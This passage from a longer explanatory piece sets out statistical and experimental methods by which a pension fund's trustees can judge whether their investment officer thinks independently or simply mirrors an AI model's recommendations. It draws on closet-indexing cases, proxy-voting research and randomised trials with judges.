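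Business strategy is closer to a board's work. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked leading models to choose between opposing strategies. The models mostly chose standing out over competing on price, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term, whatever the company's circumstances. According to Levina (2026), this held across thousands of simulations. The researchers compared such a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" (Fortune, 2026).

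The officer may agree with a model she has never consulted because she learned from the same management books that shaped its training. If she thinks a pension fund should favour patient investment in infrastructure, and the model's output recommends the same, their agreement may reflect current fashion more than this fund's circumstances.

### Advisers and separate information

Boards often pay an outside adviser to check management's proposals. If the adviser puts the officer's figures into the officer's model, the board receives three opinions that may all come from the same model. If she runs the same figures through another vendor's model, she can catch some of the first model's errors, but she won't learn from either model that the seller counted traffic during a holiday week.

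To compare these checks, suppose the original model is right 80% of the time and someone or something else agrees with it. The table's error correlations for models are rough figures, in line with those of Fortuna and Bertalanič for repeated runs and Kohli for different models. They come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

| Who agrees with the model | Own accuracy | Correlation of errors | Chance the shared answer is right |
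|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | 80% | 0.9 | 81% |
| Another vendor's model | 80% | 0.4 | 87% |
| A person with separate information | 70% | 0 | 90% |

The person is the least accurate of the three, but her agreement is worth the most because she might have information the models lack, such as her own count of the cars or what she learned from the firm that maintains the road. A person who reads only the seller's documents will share some of the model's errors, and one who asks the model first may share nearly all of them. Separate information can also help a model, so giving the second one a fresh traffic count might improve the check more than changing the vendor would.

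Knowing what an adviser looked at is therefore more useful to the trustees than knowing how many advisers they have. They could ask each adviser which models she used, what information she entered, and which facts she got from sources other than the officer's papers.

### When rival funds follow one model

The risks grow when competitors rely on the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make everyone's decisions worse on average, even if it never malfunctions and is more accurate than each user's own judgment.

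In their example, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, or it can use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every customer. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. A separate ranking would sometimes put a different person first. Under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan assume, that person is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list. A firm therefore gives up this advantage when it adopts its rival's ranking, and will do so only if the ranking is accurate enough to make up for the loss.

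Suppose the vendor's ranking is just accurate enough to make the switch worthwhile. A firm whose rival already uses the ranking gains almost nothing by using it too. But the rival's use of it hurts the firm, because a rival with better information is more likely to take the best candidate first. Each firm does better with the ranking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

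Pension funds are in this position when they compete for a handful of roads or buildings. The argument is weaker for shares in a large listed company, where one fund's purchase seldom stops another from buying. The harm may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare there.

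Shared errors are a separate danger, and using different vendors only partly removes it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model to rank applicants for the same job, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1% if the rankings were unrelated. When each firm picked a model at random from those available, about 20% still got no interview. Among pension funds, shared errors could leave a sound project without finance or lead every fund to want an unsound one. A fund that bids for the unsound one may take its rivals' interest as confirmation that the project is sound.

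Too little disagreement can be a warning that opinions are not independent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would have at least two people on each side of a yes-or-no question 61% of the time. By the same reasoning, twelve funds whose officers are each right 80% of the time would agree unanimously on only about 7% of proposals. If they agree on most proposals, something has probably aligned their opinions. Sasahara and colleagues add that easy questions can also produce unanimity, so trustees should check whether disagreement is missing on purchases where well-informed people could reasonably differ.

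## What a record of agreement and shared errors can show

Trustees who suspect their investment officer of copying the model will probably start with the list they already have of her decisions and its recommendations. In the running example, the two match on 180 of 200 proposals, or 90%. How suspicious that is depends on how often they would have matched if she had never seen the recommendations.

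### How much agreement to expect

Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% without any contact. Agreement rises with accuracy, so two people who were each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of proposals, slightly more often than the officer agrees with her model.

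A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement above the expected level with the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the officer, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 would mean that she and the model agree only as often as two independent judges with the same accuracy rates as theirs would, and a kappa of 1 would mean that they always agree.

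The result depends on how the trustees calculate expected agreement. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced kappa in 1960, calculated expected agreement from how often each judge gives each answer. The officer and the model each approve half the proposals, so they would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random, and Cohen's version gives 0.80. It doesn't account for two good judges agreeing because they are both right. For a board that knows how the proposals turned out, 0.69 is the fairer figure because it does account for this.

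That figure is also the correlation between the two judges' errors when the questions are yes-or-no and both judges are equally accurate. The formula that converts correlated errors into a number of independent votes gives the officer and the model together about 1.19 votes. Two different models counted as 1.26 votes in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, so on this measure the officer adds slightly less to the model than a second model from another vendor might.

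### Thirty errors in common

The trustees can learn very little from most of the 180 agreements, because in 150 of them the manager and the model were both right, which the merits of the proposal may explain. The 30 shared errors are more informative. If her errors had nothing to do with the model's, she would have shared about 8 of its 40, and chance alone would practically never produce 30.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice also no longer treat agreement as a sufficient measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The officer's over-reliance rate is 75% and under-reliance rate is 6%. Both would be 20% for someone equally accurate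 who judged alone.

These figures depend on the trustees knowing how every proposal turned out. In practice they seldom learn this about roads they didn't buy, but they can still count errors among the purchases. The officer approved 100 proposals, of which 20 were bad, and the model had recommended 15 of those 20. If its errors were unrelated to hers, it would have recommended about four. But the trustees would have to wait for the purchases to go wrong, which for a toll road could take most of her career.

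Even a complete record can't show that she copied. An officer who never saw a recommendation could produce almost the same table as the running example's if she worked from the same papers as the model. Suppose the papers were misleading on 37 of the 200 proposals, and she and the model each went wrong on 90% of those and 4% of the other 163. Each would make about 40 errors, and they would share about 30.

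For any table of matches and errors that copying could produce, some common cause could produce the same one. The trustees can look for likely common causes, for instance by checking whether the shared errors cluster among proposals from one seller. They could also give the 30 proposals, without the outcomes, to someone who has the same papers but no model. If that person makes most of the same mistakes, the papers are a likely explanation. But she might make those mistakes even if the officer had copied the model. To separate copying from a common cause properly, the trustees have to change what the officer sees, for example by withholding some of the model's recommendations at random.

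### The same wrong number

Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong will always match, because there is only one wrong answer. A valuation can be wrong in thousands of ways, so if a road is worth $350 million and the officer and the model both put it at $412 million, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A likelihood ratio shows how much difference this makes. An officer who copies the model will match it every time. An officer who judges alone and is right 80% of the time will match the model's answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.8 when the model is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. A shared right answer therefore favours copying over independent judgment by only 1.25 to 1, and a shared wrong answer by 5 to 1. If the officer who judges alone also gets 20% of valuations wrong, and one in twenty of her wrong figures is the same as the model's, she will match a wrong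 valuation with probability 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, so the match favours copying by 100 to 1.

That ratio depends heavily on the "one time in twenty". If she and the model both use the seller's traffic count and the usual discount rate, they might reach the same wrong figure half the time, and the ratio falls to 10 to 1. Unusual mistakes are better evidence. If the model's output includes a toll increase that appears nowhere in the papers, and her memo includes it too, she almost certainly took it from the model. Even then, the trustees have learned only where one number came from, and she may still have thought hard about whether to buy the road.

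Examiners face the same problem when two students hand in suspiciously similar answers. Statisticians have been developing tests for copying since at least the 1970s, and most of them count identical answers and compare the total with what chance would produce. Let M be the number of matches, and πᵢ the probability that the suspected student would have given the other's answer to question i without copying. Then:

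z = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

The numerator is the number of matches beyond the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the total would vary by luck. If a good student matches a right answer that she had a 90% chance of giving, the match adds only 0.1 to the excess, while matching a wrong answer that she had a 5% chance of choosing adds 0.95. The test therefore gives more weight to unlikely shared mistakes without treating them separately.

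Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, proved that no test based on the number of matches can do better at the same rate of false accusations, provided the probabilities πᵢ are known. In practice they are never known, so an examiner has to estimate them from a student's ability and the difficulty of each question, and a bad estimate can make an innocent student look guilty.

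The officer's record shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the trustees assume that, without copying, she would match the model on 80% of the proposals it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. They would expect 128 + 8 = 136 matches, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Her 180 matches are nearly eight standard deviations above that. Three would normally be enough for an accusation at odds of a thousand to one. But if 37 of the proposals came with misleading papers, as in the earlier example, the trustees should have expected about 181 matches, and her record is ordinary.

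Romero and colleagues checked their estimates on pairs of students who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. The students were Colombian fifth and ninth graders who took national exams in 2009. Each statistical test was set to wrongly flag one pair in a thousand. The version they recommend flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 per thousand, depending on the exam, while one rival flagged between 1.70 and 2.59. They then altered some answers to imitate copying and counted how many pairs each test detected.

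A board could do something similar by running the model on proposals that its officer decided before the fund had access to it. If the two agree on 88% of those, the later 90% is about what the board would expect without the model's influence. If they agree on only 70%, something changed when the fund got the model, and she may have started copying it or learned from it. The comparison can also mislead, because a recent model's training data may include how the old purchases turned out, and its answers would then reflect those outcomes rather than an assessment of the proposals.

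Large organisations need to allow for the number of comparisons too. A fund that checks ten managers against five models makes 50 comparisons, and a test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in twenty would flag two or three even if nobody had copied. Because the statistics are uncertain, Colombia's exam authority doesn't use them to convict individuals. If the test flags more than 60% of the students in a room, everyone there must resit the exam under closer supervision. A board could likewise respond to a high score with a better test rather than dismissal.

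### Funds that follow the index

The investment fund industry has a long record of attempts to catch managers who charge for their judgment but follow a public source. A share index such as the S&P 500 is a published list of companies with a weight for each. An index fund copies the list for a low fee, while an active fund charges more because its manager is supposed to choose which shares to hold. Critics call an active fund a closet indexer if it charges the higher fee but stays close to the index.

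Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, introduced a measure called active share, the percentage of a fund's portfolio that differs from its index:

active share = ½ Σ |w<sub>fund,i</sub> − w<sub>index,i</sub>|

Here w is the proportion of the money invested in company i. The sum counts every difference twice, since a fund that holds more of one company must hold less of another, and the ½ corrects for that. If an index puts half its weight in each of two companies and a fund splits its money between them 70 to 30, the fund's active share is 20%.

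Researchers usually combine active share with tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the index's. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto, 2013) explains why they need both. Suppose a manager picks one company out of twenty in each of fifty industries and keeps each industry at its index weight. Her active share is about 95%, but her returns may stay close to the index because her bets offset one another. Another manager might hold nearly the whole index with a little extra in technology. Her active share is low, but her tracking error may be high because technology shares tend to move together, whereas a closet indexer is low on both measures.

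Petajisto generally sets the limit at an active share of 60%. At any time, about half of an index by value will beat the index and half will trail it. A manager with an active share below 50% must therefore hold some shares that she doesn't expect to beat the index, presumably to avoid falling far behind it. Petajisto adds ten points on the assumption that a good manager should be able to hold only the 40% she thinks is best.

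Active share helped settle a dispute about Fidelity Magellan, once the largest mutual fund in the United States. Robert Stansky, who managed it from 1996 to 2005, denied that it was a closet indexer. Petajisto found that its active share fell by more than 30 percentage points, to 40%, in his first two years, and then stayed between 33% and 35%. The fund's growth does not explain the fall, because Stansky's predecessor raised its active share while its assets more than doubled. Over Stansky's tenure, the fund trailed the S&P 500 by about 1% a year, roughly equal to its fees.

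The Growth Fund of America is a more doubtful case. At the end of 2009 it had an active share of 54% and a tracking error of 4.4%, which put it among Petajisto's closet indexers. But it divided its $140 billion among ten managers who worked separately. Each might have made bold choices that cancelled out in the combined portfolio, because one manager bought what another avoided. Investors were still paying for something close to the index, so the classification fit the fund as a whole, even though its managers may have exercised independent judgment. A board that compares a whole investment team's decisions with a model's could likewise overlook independent judgment by individual members.

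### What happened when regulators followed up

In February 2016 the EU's securities regulator published the results of a search for closet indexers across Europe. The study, ESMA's *Supervisory work on potential closet index tracking*, began with more than 2,600 equity funds that charged over 0.65% a year and did not present themselves as index funds. It found usable data for 1,251 of them for 2012 to 2014. The proportion it flagged depended heavily on the thresholds:

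| Threshold for suspicion | Funds flagged |
|---|---|
| Active share below 60% and tracking error below 4% | 15% |
| Active share below 50% and tracking error below 3% | 7% |
| As in the row above, with the index explaining over 95% of the variation in returns | 5% |

ESMA also read the flagged funds' documents and excluded funds that disclosed they followed an index or had little freedom to depart from one. It warned that the figures were only a first step and that national regulators would have to examine the funds individually.

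Regulators in Luxembourg and Ireland mostly found less closet indexing than the statistics suggested. Luxembourg's regulator examined how managers ran the funds and what they told investors, and CSSF (2017) reported no closet indexers, with one case unfinished. Ireland's central bank screened 2,550 funds and selected 182 for further review, according to Morningstar's *Irish Regulator to Crack Down on Closet Trackers*. Dechert's *Central Bank of Ireland’s Thematic Review on Closet Indexing* (2019) notes that the bank made no findings of closet indexing. But the Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic Review of Closet Indexing* (2019) did find poor oversight by fund boards. Some funds aimed to beat their index by less than they charged certain investors, so those investors would have trailed the index even if the funds had met their targets.

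The UK's Financial Conduct Authority was harsher. It reviewed 84 suspected funds and told the managers of 64 to explain more clearly how constrained the funds were, according to Financial Planning Today's *Make fund constraints clearer, FCA tells managers after probe*. The regulator judged the other 20 funds' descriptions adequate. Investors received about £34 million in compensation.

Many of the funds that regulators cleared probably did stay close to their index, as the statistics indicated, but had told investors so. Whether that is misconduct depends on what the manager promised. Similarly, a board that hired its officer to supervise the model should expect her to agree with it most of the time, but a board that hired her for a second opinion has reason to complain if she does.

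Some false alarms are unavoidable. Danieli, Harris and Pichini (*Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes*, 2020) note that a manager can follow a genuinely active strategy and still end up with holdings or returns close to the index. They found that suspected closet indexers in the EU had slightly lower returns than other active funds. Their fees were also slightly lower, but still far higher than those of index funds.

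Being different does not make a manager good, either. Cremers and Petajisto found that the funds with the highest active share beat their indexes even after costs, and in Petajisto's later data the most active stock pickers did so by 1.26% a year. But Danieli and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of American funds by Frazzini and others, which found that the advantage of high active share was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the index each fund followed. Trustees should likewise not assume that an officer who often overrides the model is adding value.

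### DNB and its 180,000 investors

Norway's largest dispute over closet indexing reached the country's highest court. DNB Asset Management charged 1.8% a year for three funds it described as actively managed, and 0.3% for its index funds. From 2010 to 2014, the three funds had an average active share of 12.25% and a tracking error of 1.28%, the lowest of any Norwegian active funds in the comparisons presented to the court. DNB's guidelines specified a tracking error of 2% to 4%.

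DNB replied that these figures measured neither the quality of its managers' work nor the resources they put into it. Between 2005 and 2009, the funds had beaten their index by an average of 2.13% a year after costs, although much of that came from the exceptional markets of the financial crisis. The Consumer Council, which sued on behalf of about 180,000 investors, did not dispute that DNB's analysis was sound. It argued that investors had paid for a portfolio that differed from the index but had not received one.

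In *DNB Asset Management AS v. The Norwegian Consumer Council* (2020), the Supreme Court of Norway ruled unanimously for the investors. The judges treated no single statistic as decisive, but thought the two measures carried the most weight in this case. DNB had promised to seek the "highest possible relative performance", which implied that the portfolio would differ considerably from the index. The managers' research was less relevant if so little of it affected what they bought. The court upheld a refund of 0.8% of each investor's holding per year, about 286 million kroner in total.

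Low active share is also expensive, by the court's reasoning, because the fee applies to all the money but only the part of the portfolio that differs from the index can earn it back. With an active share of 12.25%, that part would have had to beat the index by nearly 15% a year to cover a fee of 1.8%.

DNB's managers may well have exercised independent judgment every day and decided each time to stay close to the index. The active-share figures showed a failure to deliver what investors had paid for, which is different from mirroring. The officer's rate of agreement with the model may be most of the evidence the trustees need if their complaint is that she adds nothing to it, but it is only a reason to look further if they suspect that she has stopped thinking.

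### Looking active

A manager who knows the threshold can arrange to meet it. EFAMA, the European fund industry's trade association, warned that a minimum tracking error might tempt managers to take more risk just to exceed it. The association has an interest in discouraging thresholds, but its point is sound, since random bets raise tracking error and active share as easily as good ones. After Fidelity replaced Stansky, Magellan's active share rose from under 40% to 66% in three months. His successor was a bold investor, but a manager with no ideas could have raised it just as quickly.

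A fund that copies one index will also look active if researchers compare it with a different one. Cremers and Petajisto originally guarded against this by comparing each fund with whichever index gave it the lowest active share. Petajisto later preferred the index named in the fund's prospectus, because the manager has publicly promised to beat it. A board faces the same problem if it compares the officer's decisions with the output of the fund's official model while she consults a different model at home.

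One advantage of active share over a count of overrides is that it weights differences by money. If the officer's 20 overrides all concerned small purchases, she would have departed from the model on 10% of proposals but perhaps on only 1% of the money. Trustees who calculate both figures can see whether she disagrees only when little is at stake. If so, she might be gaming the count, or she might know more about small deals.

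### Votes that follow the adviser

Fund managers also vote on their investors' behalf at the annual meetings of companies whose shares they hold. A large manager may face tens of thousands of votes a year on directors, executive pay and shareholders' proposals. Most managers buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis. The adviser can fill in the fund's votes in advance on an online platform, and letting them go through unexamined is called robo-voting.

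Critics first looked for robo-voting by comparing managers' votes with advisers' recommendations. *Robo-Voting Confirmed*, a paper from the American advocacy group ACCF, counted 175 asset managers, with over $5 trillion between them, that followed ISS more than 95% of the time. Paul Rose of Ohio State University used a stricter standard and, according to The Deal's *Activist Investing Today*, found 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with one of the two advisers in a single year, on both routine and non-routine matters.

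A matching rate of 95% is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because most votes are uncontroversial. Suppose an adviser sides with management on 900 of 1,000 votes. A fund that always votes with management will match the adviser 90% of the time without reading its advice. Some funds do vote this way, and *Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026) describes it as the cheapest policy for investors who don't subscribe to an adviser. A fund that copies the adviser differs from these funds only on the 100 votes where the adviser opposes management, so those are the votes to examine.

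It also helps to know which adviser a fund pays. American mutual funds report their votes each year on a form that ISS's customers and Glass Lewis's customers format differently. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) used that difference to identify the advisers of 155 fund families, which gave them over six million votes to study. A researcher can then concentrate on votes where the two advisers disagree. If each adviser's customers side with it, the merits of the proposal can't be the whole explanation. Funds may, however, have chosen the adviser whose views they already shared.

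Timing provides separate evidence. ACCF surveyed 100 companies about the 2016 and 2017 voting seasons and found that almost 20% of votes arrived within three days of an adverse recommendation. That suggests many funds were waiting for the adviser and then following it. But a fund that had finished its own research might also wait for the report, find nothing new in it and vote the same afternoon. And a fund that automatically followed the adviser could avoid attention by scheduling its votes for a week later. A board faces both problems if it records how long its officer takes between opening a recommendation and signing it. Forty approvals in ten minutes would be hard to defend, but a longer interval wouldn't show that the officer had used the time to form an independent judgment.

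Customised advice can make robo-voting look like independent judgment. Using data from a major adviser, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* that 80% of funds receive tailored recommendations, which differ substantially from the standard ones used in earlier research. A fund could therefore depart from ISS's published advice on hundreds of votes and still be robo-voting, by automatically following its own customised version. Automatic voting can also reflect a fund's own judgment. If its staff thought carefully about executive pay and wrote a policy for the adviser to apply, they exercised judgment when they wrote it, even if nobody looked at the individual votes.

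A model that follows the fund's standing instructions raises the same issue. The trustees should compare the officer's decisions with the recommendations she actually received, and ask who wrote the instructions.

### Is it wrong to follow good advice?

Many funds would admit to following their adviser and see nothing wrong with it. A fund that owns a tiny fraction of 3,000 companies can seldom change the result of a vote, and its investors would pay for any research. *Optional Shareholder Voting* treats following the adviser as a mutual fund's cheapest option. The benefit of voting well grows with the fund's stake in a company, and it becomes worthwhile to do research or cultivate access to management. On this account, a fund that automatically follows its adviser on small holdings and studies its large ones is spending its investors' money sensibly.

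The practice may also do less damage than its critics fear. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of over 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds between 2008 and 2021. The study found that robo-voting was common but not an important factor in most corporate elections. The article also quotes a US Securities and Exchange Commission commissioner who objected to "rote reliance", partly because recommendations are often not tailored to the particular fund. Hu and colleagues' finding weakens that part of the objection.

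The remaining question is whether anyone at the fund ever assessed the adviser. If someone did, the fund was deferring, but if it subscribed because everyone else did, it was mirroring. Either kind of fund would match its adviser almost perfectly and vote within hours of its report. Researchers can therefore use these measures to identify automatic voting fairly well, provided they use the right recommendations, but not to tell whether the policy behind it was reasonable.

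### When the adviser is an in-house model

The US Justice Department has withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against the proxy adviser ISS, and has raised "significant competition concerns" about the industry's concentration, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, is merging with Clarity AI in a deal that combines voting research with sustainability data and AI (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

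Some managers are dropping outside advisers. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm said it would stop using them for its votes at American companies and would instead use an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, to help analyse the votes. This addresses the complaint that two firms have too much influence over corporate elections, but it doesn't show whether the people who cast the votes will examine an AI system's recommendations more carefully than they examined ISS's.

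Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether a manager's judgment is independent. Researchers could study robo-voting because they could obtain the proxy advisers' recommendations and compare them with the votes that funds must disclose. An asset manager has no obvious reason to publish what its own system recommends. If several managers build such systems on the same model, they might still vote alike, but researchers would find no common adviser in the filings.

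The manager's own board can still make the comparison if it keeps each recommendation as she received it, along with the time, the model version, the instructions the model was given and any figures she took from it. Running the model again a year later is not an adequate substitute, because the vendor may have updated it and the manager may have phrased her question differently. The board should also keep her earlier drafts, since a valuation that changed to the model's number an hour after she saw it is better evidence of repetition than the final match alone.

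## Testing what the manager would have decided otherwise

Records show what a manager decided after she saw the model's recommendation, but not what she would have decided if the recommendation had been missing or different. Nobody can observe that for a single purchase, because she makes each decision only once. But a board can change what she sees across many decisions and compare the results.

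### Removing the recommendation or reversing it

Suppose an AI model recommended buying a toll road and the investment officer bought it. In a removal test, the board considers what she would have done without any recommendation, and in a reversal test, what she would have done if the model had recommended against buying. If her decision would have changed in either case, it depended counterfactually on the recommendation.

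A manager who copies the model can pass the removal test, even though it looks like the natural test of independence. Suppose she signs whatever the model recommends, or whatever the fund's outside adviser recommends when the model is unavailable. The adviser also liked the road, so she would have bought it without the model. Philosophers of causation call this preemption, in a different sense from Zagzebski's. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

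The reversal test catches this copier, since she would have rejected the road if the model had. But a manager who judged for herself can fail it too. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who acts for his own reasons while somebody else stands ready to make him act that way if he wavers. Suppose the officer studies the road and decides to buy it without opening the model's recommendation. Without telling her, the chief executive has asked a deputy to press her until she gives in if she departs from the model. The deputy does nothing because her decision matches the recommendation. If the model had recommended against buying, the deputy would have pressed her into rejecting the road, even though she made her actual decision entirely on her own.

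Persuasion is a much more common complication. Suppose the officer learns from the model's output that a free motorway will open beside the toll road in three years. She confirms this with the transport ministry and rejects the purchase. She fails the removal test because, without the model, she would have bought the road. She probably fails the reversal test as well, because she would not have learned about the motorway from a recommendation to buy. But she exercised independent judgment, since she would have dismissed the argument if the ministry had denied the plan.

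| Manager | If the model had been silent | If it had recommended the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the model, and would otherwise copy an adviser who agrees with it | Same decision | Different decision |
| Judges alone | Same | Same |
| Judges alone, with a deputy ready to press her | Same | Different |
| Checks and accepts an argument she would have missed | Different | Different |
| Defers to the model because of its record | Depends on her own view | Different |

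Neither test reliably separates mirroring from deference or persuasion. To tell them apart, the trustees also have to vary the quality of the model's arguments and the strength of its track record.

### Writing down an answer first

The simplest procedure is blind-first recording, in which the manager writes down her decision before she sees the model's recommendation. If the decision is a number, researchers measure how far she then moves with a ratio called the weight of advice:

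weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an officer first values a road at $100 million, the model's figure is $140 million and she settles on $130 million. She has moved $30 million of the $40 million towards the model's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser. An officer who did the same would have settled on about $113 million.

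Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how accurate she and the model are. If their errors are unrelated and neither is biased, the most accurate average gives the model this weight:

her average squared error / (her average squared error + the model's)

If the model's average squared error is a third of hers, the best weight is 0.75. She might have chosen that weight after studying the model's record, or she might habitually move most of the way to the model's estimate. The trustees can learn more from how the weight varies. A manager who assesses the advice should move further on roads where the model has good data than on those where she has private information. A constant weight suggests habit, unless the model's advantage over her is also constant.

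The ratio becomes unreliable when the manager's first answer and the model's advice are close together. If she starts at $100 million, the model's figure is $101 million and she ends at $103 million, her weight of advice is 3, although she changed her estimate by only 3%. If her first answer and the advice are identical, the ratio is undefined. A board should leave such cases out of the average and look at them separately.

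Blind-first recording takes extra time, because the officer has to complete an appraisal before she can use the tool that was supposed to shorten it. She may also do the first appraisal carelessly if she knows a better answer is coming, or stick to it afterwards because she has put it in writing. And the appraisal isn't blind if her staff have already included the model's traffic forecast in her papers, or if she has asked a similar chatbot at home.

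Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes an experiment, published in *Harvard Business Review*, that used this design with more than 300 managers and executives. They looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast what its share price would be in a month. Some then discussed the forecast in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and talked to nobody, before everyone gave a second forecast. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

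The executives clearly changed their forecasts after consulting the model, but their weight of advice can't be calculated from the averages without knowing what figure ChatGPT gave each of them. The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because everyone forecast the same share over the same month. If Nvidia had risen further, the optimists would have seemed the better forecasters. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of talking to colleagues, since each group had only one of the two. Other research gives some reason to attribute the optimism to the model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts of share returns assumed too readily that past trends would continue, and were too optimistic overall.

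### Hiding some recommendations at random

Blind-first recording shows how a manager revises an answer she has already written down, but she may work differently when she sees the recommendation from the start. Random withholding directly compares the decisions she makes with and without the recommendation in view. Suppose the officer in the running example receives another 200 proposals the following year. The model produces a recommendation for each, but a computer picks 100 proposals at random and hides their recommendations until she has recorded her decisions. She agrees with 70 of the 100 hidden recommendations and 90 of the 100 visible ones.

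The difference is 20 percentage points. Random selection makes it unlikely that the visible recommendations just happened to concern easier proposals, and the usual 95% confidence interval allows for that possibility:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.9 × 0.1/100)

This gives a range of about 9 to 31 points. Since the range excludes zero, the trustees can be fairly confident that seeing the recommendations made her agree with them more often.

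The 70 agreements she reached without seeing the model are not suspicious, since two independent judges as accurate as she and the model have been would agree about 68 times. Professional investors are also fairly predictable. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) predicted the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from the managers' past behaviour. A model can therefore match many of a manager's decisions even if she has never seen its output.

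The experiment also limits how many of her decisions the model changed. If the sample rates are accurate, she would have agreed with about 70 of the 100 visible recommendations without seeing them, but she agreed with 90. If seeing a recommendation never turned her against it, the model changed about 20 decisions, all from disagreement to agreement. But a recommendation may sometimes have turned her against a road she liked, for example because its argument was so poor. This can have happened at most ten times, because she disagreed only ten times. If it happened all ten times, the model must also have changed about 30 disagreements to agreements, for a total of about 40 changed decisions.

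| In the 100 cases where she saw the recommendation | Would have agreed anyway | Would have disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed | 60 to 70 | 20 to 30 | 90 |
| She disagreed | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

So in 20 to 30 of every 100 cases where she saw the model's recommendation, seeing it changed her answer to agreement. At least 60 of her 90 agreements would have happened without it. These bounds would be wider if they included sampling error. The board also can't tell from them which answers changed or why. She may have found the model's arguments convincing, trusted its record, or stopped thinking once she saw an answer.

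Hiding recommendations could hurt the pensioners if the model is better than the officer. The fund can avoid most of that harm by showing her the recommendation as soon as she has recorded her decision, and letting her revise it before any money moves. The trustees use her first answer for the comparison, and the fund acts on her final decision. Her revisions also show which answers the model changed. As with blind-first recording, she may not try as hard on a first answer she can revise. The board could make some first answers final, but only on small purchases, where a poor decision would do little harm.

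The method needs many decisions, so a few large ones can't show whether a manager is judging independently. If the officer had only 20 proposals in each group and agreed with 14 of the hidden recommendations and 18 of the visible ones, the difference would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 44. The trustees could not rule out that the model had no effect, or that it had changed nearly half her answers. A fund that considers four toll roads a year would need ten years to collect those 40 cases. It could add smaller purchases, but a manager who copies the model on those may study the large ones closely.

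### What happened when courts tried it

Courts have run experiments of this kind with judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone before trial and on what terms. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors didn't know which was coming next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

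In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 of 943 people (about 75%) without requiring any payment when the scores were hidden, and 705 of 948 (about 74%) when they were visible. The scores could still have affected the judge's decisions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Imai and colleagues found some suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the system rated as risky. Similarly, an investment officer could approve half of all proposals with or without the model, but approve quite different ones. The trustees should therefore compare how often she agrees with the recommendation, which the 70 and the 90 measure, and not just how often she approves.

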